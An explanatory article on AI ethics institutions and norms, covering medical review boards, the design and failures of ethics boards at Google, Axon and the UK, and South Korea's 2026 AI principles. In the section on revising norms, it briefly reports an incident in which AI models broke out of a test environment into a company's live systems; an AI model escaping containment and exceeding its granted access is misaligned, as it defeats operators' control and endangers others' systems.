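# AI ethics institutions and ethical norms for AI researchers and developers

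## What AI ethics institutions and norms are, and where they came from

AI ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since the mid-2010s, governments, universities, professional societies and companies have founded bodies to work on it, including national advisory councils, university review panels and corporate ethics boards. An AI ethics institution is a standing body that studies, advises on, writes or applies ethical norms for AI. An ethical norm is a statement of what researchers or developers ought to do, whether or not the law requires it. A principle is a norm that names only a value, such as fairness, without specifying who must do what. A code of conduct is a set of norms that assign duties to specified people or organisations.

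Many of the institutions and norms of AI ethics come from medical research, where a committee can stop a study before it begins. They fit AI poorly in one important respect, because medical committees exist to protect the people who take part in experiments, and much AI research has no human participants.

### Institutions, norms and sanctions

Arguments about AI ethics often fail to distinguish between the body that deliberates, the norm it writes down, and the sanction, or penalty for breaking a norm. Any of the three can exist without the others, and the history of medical experiments includes an example of each existing alone.

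In 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted sixteen people, most of them physicians, over experiments on concentration-camp prisoners, and sentenced seven to death. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) recounts how Andrew Ivy, a physiologist who testified for the prosecution, conceded under cross-examination that no written principles of research had existed in the United States or elsewhere before December 1946, by which time the defendants had already been indicted. Ivy overlooked guidelines that the German interior ministry had issued in 1931. The defendants were charged with and punished for murder and torture, not for breaching a code of research ethics.

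The judges then set out ten principles for experiments on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code, but the Code carried no penalties for violations. Shuster found that, fifty years later, no nation had adopted the whole Code as law and no major medical association had adopted it in full as its ethical standard.

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), is an example of an institution with no binding authority. Its members agree on recommendations by consensus and send them to the Secretary. SACHRP (2022) describes these documents as advisory and not as the department's official view, so researchers are not required to follow them.

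People regularly present evidence of one of these as evidence of another. For example, a company may point to its ethics board when asked what happens to an engineer who breaks its AI principles.

### Goals and conduct

Norms also differ in whether they govern conduct, meaning how people do the work, or goals, meaning what they may pursue at all. For a laboratory building a system to pick out faces in a crowd, questions of conduct include where the photographs come from, who can see them and whether the system makes more mistakes on darker skin. A laboratory can do well on all of these and still face the question of whether anyone should build such a system, which concerns goals. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR* that a face-recognition system with no bias could still help an authoritarian state track down dissidents.

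The Nuremberg Code mostly concerns how experiments are conducted, including consent, preparation, the experimenter's competence, the subject's right to leave and the experimenter's duty to stop. Two of its ten principles concern the aim of the work. An experiment should promise results for the good of society that no other method could supply, and its risk should never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. A strict reading would let a reviewer reject a study because its results would do society no good, but the American rules that grew out of the Code almost eliminated that option.

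### From Nuremberg to the review board

The Code made experimenters personally responsible for ensuring that their subjects consented. Over the next thirty years, medicine added review by other people. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) traces how this happened. The World Medical Association issued its Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, and later editions set out the work of research ethics committees. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher published a catalogue of clinical experiments that had put patients at undue risk, usually without telling them.

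In 1932 the US Public Health Service began the Tuskegee study, which followed hundreds of African American men, some with syphilis and some without, to record how the disease runs its course. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the Service did not offer it to the men with syphilis until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces American protections for research subjects to the law that followed, the National Research Act of 1974. The Act required any organisation that wanted federal health money for research on human subjects to set up an institutional review board (IRB). Other countries have similar committees under other names. All these committees carry out ethics review, in which they examine a project and can approve it, require changes or refuse it.

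The 1974 Act also created a national commission to work out which principles should guide such research. Its members met monthly for nearly four years and in 1979 published the Belmont Report, named after the conference centre where they had spent four days on the question. The full text, on HHS's *Read the Belmont Report* page, ties three principles to three procedures:

- respect for persons, which leads to informed consent;
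- beneficence, the duty to avoid harm and do good, which leads to a weighing of risks against benefits;
- justice, which leads to fair selection of subjects, so that the poor and the institutionalised do not carry the risks for everybody else.

The commissioners wanted principles because detailed rules conflict with one another and fail in complicated cases. But the principles were not enforceable on their own. Jordan dates the enforceable version to 1991, when the Common Rule applied one set of regulations to research sponsored by eighteen federal departments and agencies.

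HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out the current rules for IRBs. An IRB has at least five members of varied backgrounds. At least one works mainly in science and one outside it, and at least one has no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest do not take part in the review. A study needs approval from a majority of the members present at a meeting, unless it is low-risk and qualifies for a faster review. If the board refuses a study, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. It can suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a project that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has refused. Human-subjects research that has not met the rule may not receive federal funds. If the head of a federal department finds a material failure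 to comply, they can end support for the project and count the failure against later funding applications.

An IRB therefore combines an institution, a norm and a sanction. This is probably why, as Jordan notes, people who call for ethical oversight of AI research so often propose an IRB.

Nobody knows how well institutional review boards (IRBs) work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted about 2,300 of them in the United States. The Department of Health and Human Services office that oversees them aimed to do three or four routine inspections a year, while the Food and Drug Administration averaged 133 inspections of all kinds a year. Neither agency had assessed how well the reviews protect research subjects, partly because no validated measure exists. In 2009, GAO reported that its investigators had made up a fake medical device and gotten a commercial IRB's approval to test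 it on people.

### What an IRB may weigh

Before approving a study, an IRB must find that its procedures minimise risk to the subjects and that the remaining risk is reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The researchers must also select subjects fairly, seek consent unless the board waives it, and protect privacy where it is at stake.

The drafters were just as explicit that members should not count among the risks the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", and the text gives effects on public policy as an example. Members are therefore meant to count the value of new knowledge in a study's favour without considering the damage that others might do with it.

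The Belmont commissioners had taken a wider view, which included risks to families and to society at large as well as to the individual subject. In a footnote, they declined to make policy on "social experimentation" and left that to a successor body.

The narrow rule is defensible because five or ten people at one university have no special ability to predict what society will do with a finding, and a power to refuse research based on such predictions would be easy to abuse. The rule's drawbacks are tolerable in medicine because the worst foreseeable harm of a drug trial usually falls on the people taking the drug, whereas with AI the worst harm usually falls on people who were never in the study.

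### Why much AI research falls outside

If the team in the earlier face-recognition example trains its model on photographs from public websites, the project could miss ethics review for any one of several reasons.

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. It often doesn't cover work that a company pays for itself, so much of the most advanced AI development falls outside it. The work must also count as research, defined as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Some developers argue that collecting data merely to train or test one algorithm does not qualify. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) accepts this only for an algorithm that never leaves its original dataset. It argues that a tool for wider use resembles a new diagnostic test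 and should have the same oversight.

The research must also involve a human subject, which HHS defines as a living individual about whom the investigator obtains information, either by dealing with the person or by using identifiable private information. A faster training method or a proof about learning algorithms involves no such person. Many boards go further and treat a study as outside their remit whenever its topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour. This was the practice at Stanford, where Bernstein and colleagues work, and they conclude that it leaves most AI research outside IRB review. SACHRP, which has only an advisory role, disputes this reading. It considered the case of faces scraped from websites and held that the drafters never meant boards to ask whether such pictures are really "about" the people in them.

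Even a project with human subjects may be exempt from the Common Rule if it reuses identifiable private information that is publicly available. Reuse is also exempt if the researcher records the data so that nobody can readily tell who the subjects are, does not contact them and does not try to re-identify them. SACHRP thought these two exemptions could cover much AI research, but called the result "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" because the exemptions predate the common use of very large datasets. Someone who combines several anonymous datasets can often work out who is in them, and people who post holiday photographs have not obviously agreed to their use in training surveillance systems. The 2018 rule required federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" within a year and at least every four years after that. In October 2022 SACHRP called the re-examination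 overdue.

The few remaining projects would get a light review. SACHRP expected boards to class them as minimal risk and to waive consent, because asking millions of people is impracticable. It also expected most boards to read the rule against considering long-range effects as excluding harm to groups, such as profiling or reinforcing an existing bias, which is the harm that concerns critics of face recognition.

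People disagree about how to close the gap. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* grants that worries about IRB "mission creep" are legitimate, but still recommends that boards try to reduce risks to living people whom a study endangers without making them subjects. This would plainly help a pedestrian near an experimental self-driving car, but it is much less clear whether it would help a loan applicant whom a finished system later turns down.

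The University of Washington revised its interpretation of "human subject" so that some AI research on de-identified data now needs IRB review. Stanford left its IRB unchanged and set up a separate panel, the Ethics and Society Review, to examine risks to society before the university releases certain grants. Jordan proposed a new kind of committee, modelled mainly on the biosafety boards that oversee work with recombinant DNA.

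### From computing codes to compulsory procedures

Computing had its own norms long before anyone proposed review boards for AI. The Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computer scientists, adopted a code of professional conduct in 1972 and rewrote it in 1992 and 2018. Each version addressed members of the profession, whatever kind of software they wrote.

Norms specific to AI multiplied quickly from about 2016, when several large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI. The Asilomar AI Principles followed in 2017, and Google's AI Principles and the Montréal Declaration in 2018. Between April and June 2019, a European Union expert group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, the OECD adopted its AI Principles, a Beijing research academy released the Beijing AI Principles, and an expert group under China's science ministry issued national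 principles. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. By then, a review cited by Bernstein and colleagues had found 63 sets of AI principles.

Nearly all of this was soft law: guidelines, declarations and voluntary standards that guide conduct but are not legally binding. Soft law is quick to make, and a government or company can sign up to it without changing a statute or accepting liability. Because it is so easy to adopt, critics suspected ethics washing, the use of ethics bodies or statements to look responsible or keep regulation away without changing conduct.

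National bodies appeared during the same years. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, Germany's Data Ethics Commission and Singapore's advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data all date from 2018. As with Tuskegee, a medical scandal led China to act. It set up its National Science and Technology Ethics Committee in 2019, after a scientist there announced the birth of gene-edited babies.

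In the 2020s some of the procedures became compulsory, unlike the Asilomar principles, which laboratories could ignore without penalty. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors in 2020 to include a statement on the wider effects of their work. Stanford's panel began work at about the same time, and researchers who skip its ethics review do not get the grant. The European Union passed its AI Act, a binding law, in 2024. China issued general rules for the ethics review of science and technology in 2023 and rules specific to AI in 2026.

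## Founding an institution: mandate, money, members and powers

Founders of an ethics body make many of their most important decisions before its first meeting, and those decisions are hard to reverse. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, makes this argument about public institutions for AI, on the grounds that they are hard to change once they exist and that governments tend to use existing bodies when something unexpected happens. She adds that building a new institution may be quicker and cheaper than reforming an old one, which may help to explain why there are so many new ones.

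Stix sorts the founder's decisions into purpose, geography (who may join and how far the body's authority reaches) and capacity (its people and infrastructure). Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) wrote *How to design an AI ethics board* for companies. They ask what the board is responsible for, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it needs. Both lists rightly put purpose first, because a body that only writes reports can manage with little money and no powers, while one meant to stop a product needs a good deal of both.

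### What the body is for

A founder can set up an institution to do research, give advice, write standards or conduct reviews. Research gives staff the most freedom, but developers can ignore the findings. Scholars at a university institute choose their own questions, can spend three years on one, and can conclude that a whole line of work is a mistake without a product launch depending on the answer.

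Advising policymakers brings ethicists closer to decisions. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission set up the group's predecessor in 1991 to deal with biotechnology and widened the remit to all of science and technology in 1997. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *From Ethical Analysis to Policy Impact*, an account of a 2026 webinar, the group's vice-chair, Nils-Eric Sahlin, recommends that advisers start by asking policymakers what they need, admit which values they bring to the question, and not pretend to have all the answers. This approach is modest and probably realistic, but it leaves policymakers free to make the wrong decision even when they understand the ethical question.

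Standard-setting turns broad agreement into rules engineers can apply. On 27 November 2026, China founded a national science and technology ethics society at Fudan University in Shanghai. Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026) lists the society's tasks, which include norms and standards, professional advice, training and international exchange. Its first president, Mei Hong, wants the society to connect natural scientists and engineers with scholars in the humanities and social sciences.

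Stix also describes a coordinator, which is similar to a standard-setter but aligns the guidelines, certification schemes and tests that other organisations have already produced. It gives its members neutral ground for discussion and helps them avoid repeating each other's work. But a coordinator can amplify only what its members agree on, so it may overlook the interests of countries or groups outside it, and the members with the most resources are likely to shift the shared position towards their own. Admitting more members partly corrects these problems but slows the coordinator's work.

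Review is the most demanding task because reviewers have to examine particular projects or products and may have to stop them. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company board could act like an institutional review board, but check the safety and ethics of model releases and publications as well as the protection of research subjects. They consider the decision to release a model one of the most important points to intervene. An internal committee at the AI company DeepMind has already done something similar, playing a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

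Company ethics boards can also advise directors on research priorities, new investors and military partnerships, interpret the company's AI principles in hard cases, or take reports from whistleblowers. But extra tasks can do harm. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may look for risks less carefully if they rely on the board to find them. This loss outweighs the benefit if the board has time only for a quick check.

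Some tasks are also hard to combine in one institution. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation began as an adviser to the government. Three years later, the government made its primary role putting the government's own data and AI policy into practice (ministerial statement, UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021). This has a benefit, because people who help build a system learn things that outside critics don't. But staff who are helping a department adopt AI are poorly placed to advise its minister against adopting it.

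### Who hosts it

A company can set up its ethics board inside the firm or contract with a separate legal entity. Schuett and colleagues find that an internal board gets information more easily, because its members know whom to ask and understand how the firm works. But senior managers can disband it at any time, and members who argue against a profitable product have to oppose their own employer. An external board is more independent, can hold the company to a contract, and could build up expertise by serving several companies at once. However, few companies will agree to one, because it would limit what they can do.

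Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post. Meta pays into a trust, the trust funds a limited company, and that company contracts with the board's members. Meta appoints the trustees, so the board is not completely separate from it, but a Facebook manager who dislikes a ruling cannot simply dismiss the person who wrote it.

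Governments can disband their own bodies just as easily, and the British centre shows how this can happen gradually. Ministers first intended to establish the centre in statute as soon as possible to strengthen its independence. In the 2021 statement they called its status as an expert committee adequate and dropped the plan for the time being, which left them able to change or close the centre without a vote in Parliament. They also decided that it would not report to Parliament separately from its parent department.

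The centre's advisory board held its last meeting on 5 September 2023. The minutes, from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023), list seven members and a guest, Sir John Whittingdale, who as minister had announced the 2021 changes. The board closed four days later. The Next Web's *UK quietly dismisses independent AI advisory board, alarming tech sector* (2023) relayed a report that officials had updated the board's webpage in a way that sent subscribers no email alert. The government said, in an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023) page, that the members' fixed terms had ended. This was true, but a government that still wanted an independent board would have appointed new members.

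The government then renamed the CDEI. Its news story *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* said the new name reflected the mission more accurately. A minister later maintained that the new name had not changed the remit, although the functions had evolved over time (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025). In January 2025 the department split the unit's staff among three of its other teams. The unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) presents the split as a way of putting specialists close to the work. That is a real advantage, but the split left Britain without its national data ethics body.

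The same announcement promised a new advisory panel, which took more than a year to meet. According to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, the panel has an independent chair and 14 outside members, and gives ministers and senior officials advice, challenge and scrutiny. Its members include Neil Lawrence, who was interim chair of the board that closed in 2023. The panel first met on 2 March 2026 and met again in June, according to its chair's report in the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026). In July the government announced that it would break up the panel's parent department (*Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, 2026). Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that the Government Digital Service would move to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and responsibility for AI strategy would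 go to the Cabinet Office, which would leave the panel advising a department that does not set the strategy.

China's national ethics committee also changed hosts in 2023, when a reorganisation of Party and state bodies turned it from a coordinating body of the State Council, China's cabinet, into an expert committee under the Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. This puts the committee close to the people who set research policy and makes it unlikely to disagree with them publicly.

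### Who pays

University institutes have a better claim to independence than company boards, since a professor with tenure is hard to dismiss. But they need money, and two of the best-known European ones got it from donors with an interest in the subject. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) founded its Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in 2019 with a promise of $7.5 million over five years from Facebook. Oxford announced its Institute for Ethics in AI the same year, funded from a £150 million gift to the humanities by Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone, which has since become a large owner of data centres.

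Critics of such gifts argue that funders shape research even if they never ask for a particular result. A donor chooses which field and university to support, and so which scholars get a salary and a platform. Those scholars know who might renew the grant. A researcher at a company-funded institute may find it easier to write about fairness in hiring software, where the company would like help, than about whether the company should be allowed to grow larger. This bias doesn't require anyone to falsify results, and peer review can't detect it because reviewers don't see the papers that were never written.

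Schuett and colleagues also worry that a company that pays a board directly can use the money as leverage over the board's decisions. They prefer an indirect arrangement such as Meta's, in which the company pays the board through a trust that it funds several years in advance.

One reply from defenders of donor-funded institutes is that a donor who gives an endowment, a lump sum that the university invests, cannot threaten to withdraw it afterwards. This protects the institute from pressure over renewal, but it requires much more money upfront. Facebook's promise to Munich came to $1.5 million a year. A university that spends 4% of an endowment annually would need $37.5 million to produce the same income, five times what Facebook offered. Endowments on that scale come from very rich people or companies, so the donor's original choice of field and institution matters even more.

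Universities can also publish the contract. Readers can then check whether the donor has a say in appointments, sees papers before publication or can stop paying without giving a reason. Publication costs little and has few drawbacks if the university releases the whole text early enough for people to object, but it doesn't address unwritten expectations.

If the institute has several donors, no single one can close it by withdrawing. This helps less if the donors share interests. Five competing technology companies, for example, may all prefer research on voluntary standards to research on liability. Combining company money, public grants and the university's own budget is more secure, but someone has to spend much of each year applying for funds.

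Of these remedies, I expect an endowment from a donor outside the industry would help most, but such donors are rare. Public money is the usual alternative, but public funders have interests too. The European Group depends on the European Commission for its budget and secretariat. Under *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021), the Commission department responsible for the group agrees its work programme, and the Commission sets a deadline for each piece of advice it requests. The group can propose subjects, but the department has to agree to them.

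The Commission can keep a question off the group's agenda much more easily than it can suppress an opinion, because the group must publish each opinion immediately and send it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Members who disagree can attach their reasons under their own names.

### Who sits on it

The European Group recruits its members through an open call. Applicants declare their interests and are assessed by a three-person committee. The President of the Commission then appoints up to 15 members, who may serve up to three terms of at most three years each. The department aims for a balance of expertise, geography and gender. The procedure is slow, and the head of the institution that receives the advice still makes the final choice, but anyone who objects to a member can see how that person was chosen.

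Companies have fewer conventions to follow when appointing an ethics board. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a formation committee choose the first members, because directors often lack the time or knowledge to do it well. They want the board to choose its own later members so that the company cannot gradually steer it. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's own code, and the company's dislike of a decision should never count as one.

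Most of the boards studied had between ten and twenty members. A large board can take on more cases and represent more kinds of people, including those whom AI systems have harmed in the past. A small board reaches agreement sooner, but one member's conflict of interest affects its decisions more. Seniority also involves a trade-off, because directors listen to eminent people, but eminent people tend to be busy, and junior people often do the actual work.

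Pay affects how much work members can do. Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and other police equipment, paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two official meetings, or $15,000 in total. Members of Meta's board work part-time for a reported six-figure salary, out of an annual budget of $20 million. The European Group's members worked without pay until the European Commission's *Decisión (UE) 2024/1997 de la Comisión* (2024) gave them €450 for a full day, for up to 40 days a year. The maximum of €18,000 a year suits people who already have another salary. Generous pay widens the choice of candidates and gives members something to lose by resigning.

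### How Google's council collapsed

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders who would advise it on the ethics of its AI work. The council was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. Google closed it on 4 April, before it had met.

Two of the appointments to the council caused most of the controversy. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google employees objected to her public statements about transgender people and circulated an open letter against her appointment. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and less than a year earlier staff protests had led Google to give up Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher also appointed to the council, announced on Twitter that he would not serve.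 Google then dissolved the council.

Schuett and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the choice of the first members, and the timing supports them. Google never refused the council a document or overruled its advice, so neither poor information nor weak powers can explain the collapse. Giving the same eight members a veto would probably have caused more controversy.

Picking eight people to whom nobody objected might not have been better, because a council without conservatives or anybody from the defence business would lack views that many of the people affected by AI hold. The employees made the serious objection that a seat on an ethics council is also an honour, and that Google was honouring someone whose positions threatened their colleagues. A formation committee could not have resolved that disagreement, but it could have brought it into the open before the names were final,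 giving Google time to change the list or defend it.

The dispute over appointments ended the council because of how Google had set it up. Google had chosen the members, so each appointment looked like an endorsement by the company. The council had no separate legal existence or money, so closing it was the easiest way to end the crisis, and Google could do so in an afternoon. If Google had already paid several years' funding into an independent trust, it would have had more reason to replace a member or wait for the criticism to pass.

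### Whether decisions bind, and what the body can find out

Axon's board lasted longer and failed for a different reason. It worked for three years, published two annual reports and had staff support from the Policing Project, an outside organisation. In June 2022 Axon announced plans for drones carrying Tasers in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members publicly resigned. They had no veto over the drones, and Axon had shown that it could make its most controversial decision of the year without them.

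A company can give its ethics board a veto by contract. Schuett and colleagues point out that even this power is limited, because a company that ignores a binding decision faces no legal consequence worse than liability for breach of contract. The contract might also let the directors overrule the ethics board, for example if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board did. It is almost impossible to make an internal board's decisions binding, since a firm cannot easily sue itself. In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board was the only company ethics board whose decisions bound its company, and its power covers decisions about posts, which cost Meta much less than cancelling a product would.

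Binding powers make an ethics board more effective and the company's commitment more believable. One objection is that company directors can legally delegate only some of their authority. Another is accountability, because a board that can stop a product has power over employees, customers and shareholders who did not elect it, so someone would need to oversee the board.

Advisers without a veto can still apply pressure by publishing their advice, resigning, or giving employees and shareholders an argument to use. These methods all depend on public attention, so they work best on decisions that make a good news story, such as putting armed drones in schools, and poorly on decisions such as which data to train a credit-scoring model on.

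A board's voting and meeting rules can prevent it from acting. It may be unable to decide anything if the quorum (the number who must attend for a vote to count) is too high, and it cannot respond to a sudden release if only the company can call an urgent meeting.

These powers are of little use to a board that learns about a product from the press. Internal members see a good deal by default, but external members depend on public sources and on what the company chooses to send them. Schuett and colleagues note that managers can leave things out, send them late, or hide the important page in a very long document. The board can formally request documents and build relationships with a few employees it trusts, but a member who attends two meetings a year doesn't have time for this. Whistleblowers correct for management's optimism, though their accounts may be too negative. Internal auditors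 and outside assurance firms are probably the most objective sources, so a founder who can secure only one right of access should ask for their reports.

The European Group's mandate gives it no right to demand documents. The Commission department may commission studies and invite experts on the group's behalf, which again leaves the host in charge of the evidence. Since 2026 the group has had more help through the Ethics Advice Mechanism, in which the secretariat deals with policymakers and defines each task, a project named SAEGE gathers evidence, and the group writes the recommendations. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists SAEGE's work as literature reviews, expert consultations, workshops and "horizon scanning", a search for ethical problems that have not yet reached policymakers. The EU pays for this work too, but regular scanning gives the group grounds to propose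 subjects that nobody in the Commission had thought to ask about.

### The bodies compared

The table covers the bodies whose design is public enough to compare, with Meta's board as the one example of binding decisions.

| Body | Main task | Host and money | Members | Powers and information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Group on Ethics | Advice on science and technology policy | European Commission | Up to 15, appointed by the Commission President after an open call | Advisory; publishes its opinions; no right to demand documents |
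| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (UK, 2018–2025) | Advice, then carrying out data and AI policy | Government department | Advisory board on fixed terms until 2023 | No statutory footing |
| Responsible AI Advisory Panel (UK) | Advice and challenge on government AI | Government Digital Service | Independent chair and 14 outsiders | Advisory; ministers attend |
| Science and technology ethics society (China) | Norms, advice, training, links between disciplines | Founded at Fudan University; Xinhua names no funder | Led by Mei Hong | Xinhua mentions no power to bind anyone |
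| Institute for Ethics in AI, Oxford | Research and teaching | University; Schwarzman's gift | Academic staff | Publication only |
| Institute for Ethics in AI, TUM | Research | University; initially Facebook | Academic staff | Publication only |
| Aether committee, Microsoft | Advice to the company's leaders | Microsoft | 20 | Advisory; brings engineers into its working groups |
| External advisory council, Google (2019) | Advice on AI ethics | Google | 8 outsiders chosen by Google | Advisory; planned public summaries |
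| Oversight Board, Meta | Rulings on users' posts | Trust and limited company, with Meta's money | 22 | Binding on individual posts |

Almost every body in the table gives advice that its host is free to reject, an arrangement that hosts presumably prefer. A body's influence therefore depends heavily on habits that no founding document can guarantee, such as officials answering its reports.

### Which bodies remain, and which exist only on paper

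The European Group was active in late 2026. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement with the Commission's chief scientific advisers, came out on 16 November and was the group's fourth piece of advice that year. The group had 11 members in February, according to EU Reporter's *European Group on Ethics publishes opinion on how a just green transition* (2026), four below its maximum. The term of its chair, Barbara Prainsack, runs until 2028, according to the University of Vienna's *Barbara Prainsack, Chair of the European Group on Ethics*. The Fudan society had just opened. Microsoft's Aether committee was advising the company's leaders in 2023, according to Schuett and colleagues. The British centre, Google's council and Axon's original board no longer exist, though Axon announced a replacement board in late 2022 that comments on a limited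 number of products.

An ethics body can also keep its name and webpage while doing nothing, which makes it useful for ethics washing. The clearest sign of inactivity is that it does not meet. In a case unrelated to AI, the EU agreed to create a common ethics body for its own politicians and officials. *The EU Ethics Body is the next victim of Europe’s New Right* (Alemanno, 2026) reports that the body had yet to hold its first meeting two and a half years after the signing. Alemanno blames a majority in the European Parliament, although the Parliament had campaigned for the body.

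Other signs take more looking for:

- Members' terms run out and nobody announces successors, as happened to the British centre's board.
- The host makes its most controversial decisions without asking the body, as Axon did.
- The body has no budget or staff of its own, so its members can read only what the host sends them.
- It publishes the names of its members and nothing about their work. The British panel has promised to post its minutes, which gives outsiders an easy way to check.
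- Its members take up only the subjects that the host suggests.

None of these is proof, because a young body may have little to publish and some useful advice has to stay private for a time. A better test is to ask which recommendation the host last rejected, and why. If the host has rejected nothing in several years, either the advisers have been very persuasive or they have learned to avoid unwelcome recommendations.

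## Writing norms for researchers and developers

Most new ethics bodies begin by writing a set of norms. The drafters collect the values they want to protect, settle on a short list of principles, turn these into duties for particular people, test the duties on cases, and later revise the text. Many drafters stop after listing principles, which is why hundreds of documents include transparency as a principle but far fewer specify what a developer should disclose, to whom and by when.

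### The drafting procedure

South Korea rewrote its national AI principles in 2026 and published drafts along the way, so outsiders could follow the early steps. The science ministry and a state research institute, KISDI, set up a committee of nine experts to discuss the direction and a working group of eight to write the principles. Digital Today reports that they came from fields including AI, law and philosophy, and held seven meetings. Their draft of 28 May listed three values (human dignity, the common good of society and the trustworthiness of technology) and six principles: human autonomy, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, sustainability, safety, and transparency.

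The first draft, by 17 specialists, omitted accountability, which had been one of the ten requirements in the government's 2020 guidelines (listed at the time by Asia Economy). The specialists had either dropped it or assumed that the other principles covered it. The ministry then received 116 written comments during a comment period of about six weeks. 최 (2026), in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점*, reports that the second draft, which officials took to a public forum on 14 August, made accountability a separate principle. The comment period corrected the specialists' omission, which is a good argument for seeking public comment.

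The relevant ministries (관계부처 합동) jointly issued the final text, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), on 21 August and announced it on 24 August. Its seven principles are human-centredness, privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability, and transparency. Sustainability had been raised to a value, replacing the trustworthiness of technology. By then the government had collected 153 opinions, according to Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026).

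Drafters turn principles into duties by deciding who has to act. The ministries did part of this in an annex, which splits each of the text's twenty sentences into roles for suppliers (anyone who plans, develops, provides or runs an AI system), users, and government and society. PyTorchKR's *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'* (2026), a summary for software developers, counts 126 roles, 41 of them for suppliers.

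In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) argues that ethics guidelines rarely turn into engineering practice, and proposes gates at every stage from data collection to monitoring after release. A model passes a gate only if it meets numerical thresholds for performance and safety, passes legal and procedural checks, and stays within carbon and water budgets. Each gate has a measurable trigger, a process for referring failures to someone senior, and records for an auditor. Catapang describes how to test the gates but reports no test, so the paper is not yet evidence that the method works.

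Drafters can use cases to find where the duties they write fail. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) published its 2018 Code with fictional examples and a four-step method for working through them, called CARE (ACM, 2018): consider who is affected, analyse how the Code applies, review the possible actions, and evaluate the decision.

In one example, a medical researcher called Quinn has built a tool that links anonymous genetic results, clinical diagnoses and social media posts. An ethics review board approved the study. Quinn then finds a bug that wrongly merges some people's records, and suggests publishing the source code so that others can look for more bugs. An outsider with the tool might be able to identify people in the data, so the Code's clauses on harm and privacy weigh against publication, while its clause on professional review weighs in favour. The ACM's ethicists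 advise the team to go back to the board and to consider sharing the code only on request and under restrictions. They also warn that the board may lack the technical knowledge to see that releasing the code amounts to releasing the data.

The ACM wrote these cases for teaching, but a drafting group could do the same exercise before publishing. Working through Quinn's case, the group would see that two of its duties conflict and that a review board's approval doesn't resolve the conflict.

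Revision is the step drafters most easily postpone. The ACM let 26 years pass between its second and third codes, and its president admitted that in 1992 many members had seen computing work as purely technical. South Korea revised its 2020 guidelines after six years. According to PyTorchKR's summary, the incidents officials cited for the new version included one in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2026 text adds a principle of reliability, which covers whether a system stays within the authority its operators gave it. The ministries promise regular reviews but have set no date for the first.

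### Agreement on words

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena made the best-known comparison of AI ethics documents in 2019. They collected 84 documents and sorted the contents under eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the duty not to cause harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in only 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. In 2023 Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues made a similar comparison of 200 documents, using 17 principles. Transparency again came first, in more than four-fifths of the documents, followed by reliability and safety, then fairness, each in about three-quarters.

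These counts measure which subjects drafters thought worth mentioning. They give a company's web page the same weight as a text that governments negotiated for two years. Drafters also copy from each other, so the tenth document to mention transparency may add little to the other nine. Jobin and her co-authors found that the documents differed on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they bind and how to carry them out.

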